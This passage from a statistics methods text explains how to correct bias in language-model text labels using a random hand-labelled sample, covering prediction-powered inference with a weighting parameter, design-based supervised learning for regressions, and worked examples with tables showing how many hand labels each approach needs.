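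**estimated share = average model label on the unlabelled texts + average of (hand label − model label) on the hand-labelled texts**

The first part is the biased estimate and the second is the measured error. In an invented example, a researcher has 10,000 texts and picks 500 at random for hand labelling. The results for those 500 are:

| | Model: "present" | Model: "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand label: "present"** | 205 | 20 |
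| **Hand label: "absent"** | 100 | 175 |

The model labels 60% of the other 9,500 texts "present". In the sample of 500, it makes 100 false positives and 20 false negatives, so the average error is (20 − 100) / 500, or −16 points. Adding this to 60% gives an estimated share of 44%. The variance is 0.214 for the errors and 0.24 for the model's labels, so the standard error is √(0.214/500 + 0.24/9,500), or 2.1 points, and the 95% interval is about 40% to 48%.

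That is hardly better than ignoring the model. The 500 hand labels alone give 45%, with an interval of plus or minus 4.4 points instead of 4.2. A refined version adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the model:

**estimated share = average hand label + λ × (average model label on the unlabelled texts − average model label on the hand-labelled texts)**

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as hand labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 44.5% plus or minus 3.7 points. Getting the same precision without a model would take about 710 hand labels.

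The next table compares the methods for 500 randomly chosen, hand-labelled texts and a very large number of unlabelled texts. Each cell gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Method | Invented example | Llama, Openness, minimal | Llama, Openness, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.5 | 26 | Over 100 |
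| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

With the best λ, a poor model does no harm because the method falls back on the hand labels. Fiedler's simulations support this, since the weighted version's coverage stayed close to the nominal 95% as J fell.

### Correcting a regression

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each text, so that the researcher can run an ordinary regression afterwards. It was introduced for this purpose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). Texts without a hand label keep the model's label. For the others,

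**corrected label = model label + (hand label − model label) / probability of being chosen for hand labelling**

If the researcher hand-labels a random tenth of the texts, a false positive in that sample becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, and a false negative becomes 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10. These values make no sense as labels, but each one also corrects for about nine similar errors in the unchecked texts, so the averages are right. The averages within each group are right too, because if the model wrongly flags more tweets by Republicans, the sample will contain more corrections for Republicans.

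Texts can have different probabilities of being sampled, so a researcher may oversample difficult ones, but every probability must be known and above zero. The method fails if the researcher simply labels the newest or easiest texts.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested the correction on the legislators' tweets. The corrected party difference was within about 0.02 of the benchmark for all ten combinations, including one that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. However, the estimates were less precise than those from hand labels alone. With a tenth of the tweets hand-labelled, the 95% interval was 0.25 wide using only the hand labels, 0.30 with the best combination and 0.46 with the worst. Combining three open models gave an interval about as wide as the hand labels alone did, so the models' labels added almost nothing on this question.

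### How many hand labels does it take?

One objection to corrections that need human labels is that researchers choose zero-shot classification to avoid labelling texts by hand. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera themselves say that if a correction always needs human labels, it is fair to ask why researchers should use a language model.

The researcher needs a labelled sample anyway to check accuracy, and the same sample can be used to estimate the class's share if it is random. How much the model reduces hand labelling depends on the correlation between its labels and the true ones. With very many unlabelled texts and the best λ, the number of hand labels needed is the number needed without the model multiplied by (1 − correlation²). The table shows this for a class with a true share of about 50% and an interval of plus or minus five points.

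| Correlation with true labels | Hand labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | 385 |
| 0.03 (Llama, Openness, enriched) | 384 |
| 0.17 (Llama, Openness, minimal) | 374 |
| 0.56 (invented example) | 264 |
| 0.80 | 139 |
| 0.90 | 73 |

A few hundred labels are thus enough to estimate a single rate, and an accurate model can reduce that to fewer than a hundred. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano likewise note in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) that prediction-powered inference helps mainly when the model is fairly accurate and unlabelled data are plentiful. Very small samples are risky because the researcher must also estimate λ from them. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels. With 15 or more, its corrected tests kept false positives near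 the intended rate in simulations with biased judges.

Regressions usually need more labels because they compare subgroups and the effects may be small. Baumann and colleagues found that combining human and model labels without a correction gave false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. One correction reduced this to the intended 5% with only 100 hand labels. But corrections also raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 hand labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%.

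All of these methods treat the hand labels as the truth, but a coder can't determine the writers' questionnaire scores by reading their essays. To estimate how many students in a new collection would score high on Openness, a researcher would have to give the questionnaire to a random sample of the writers.
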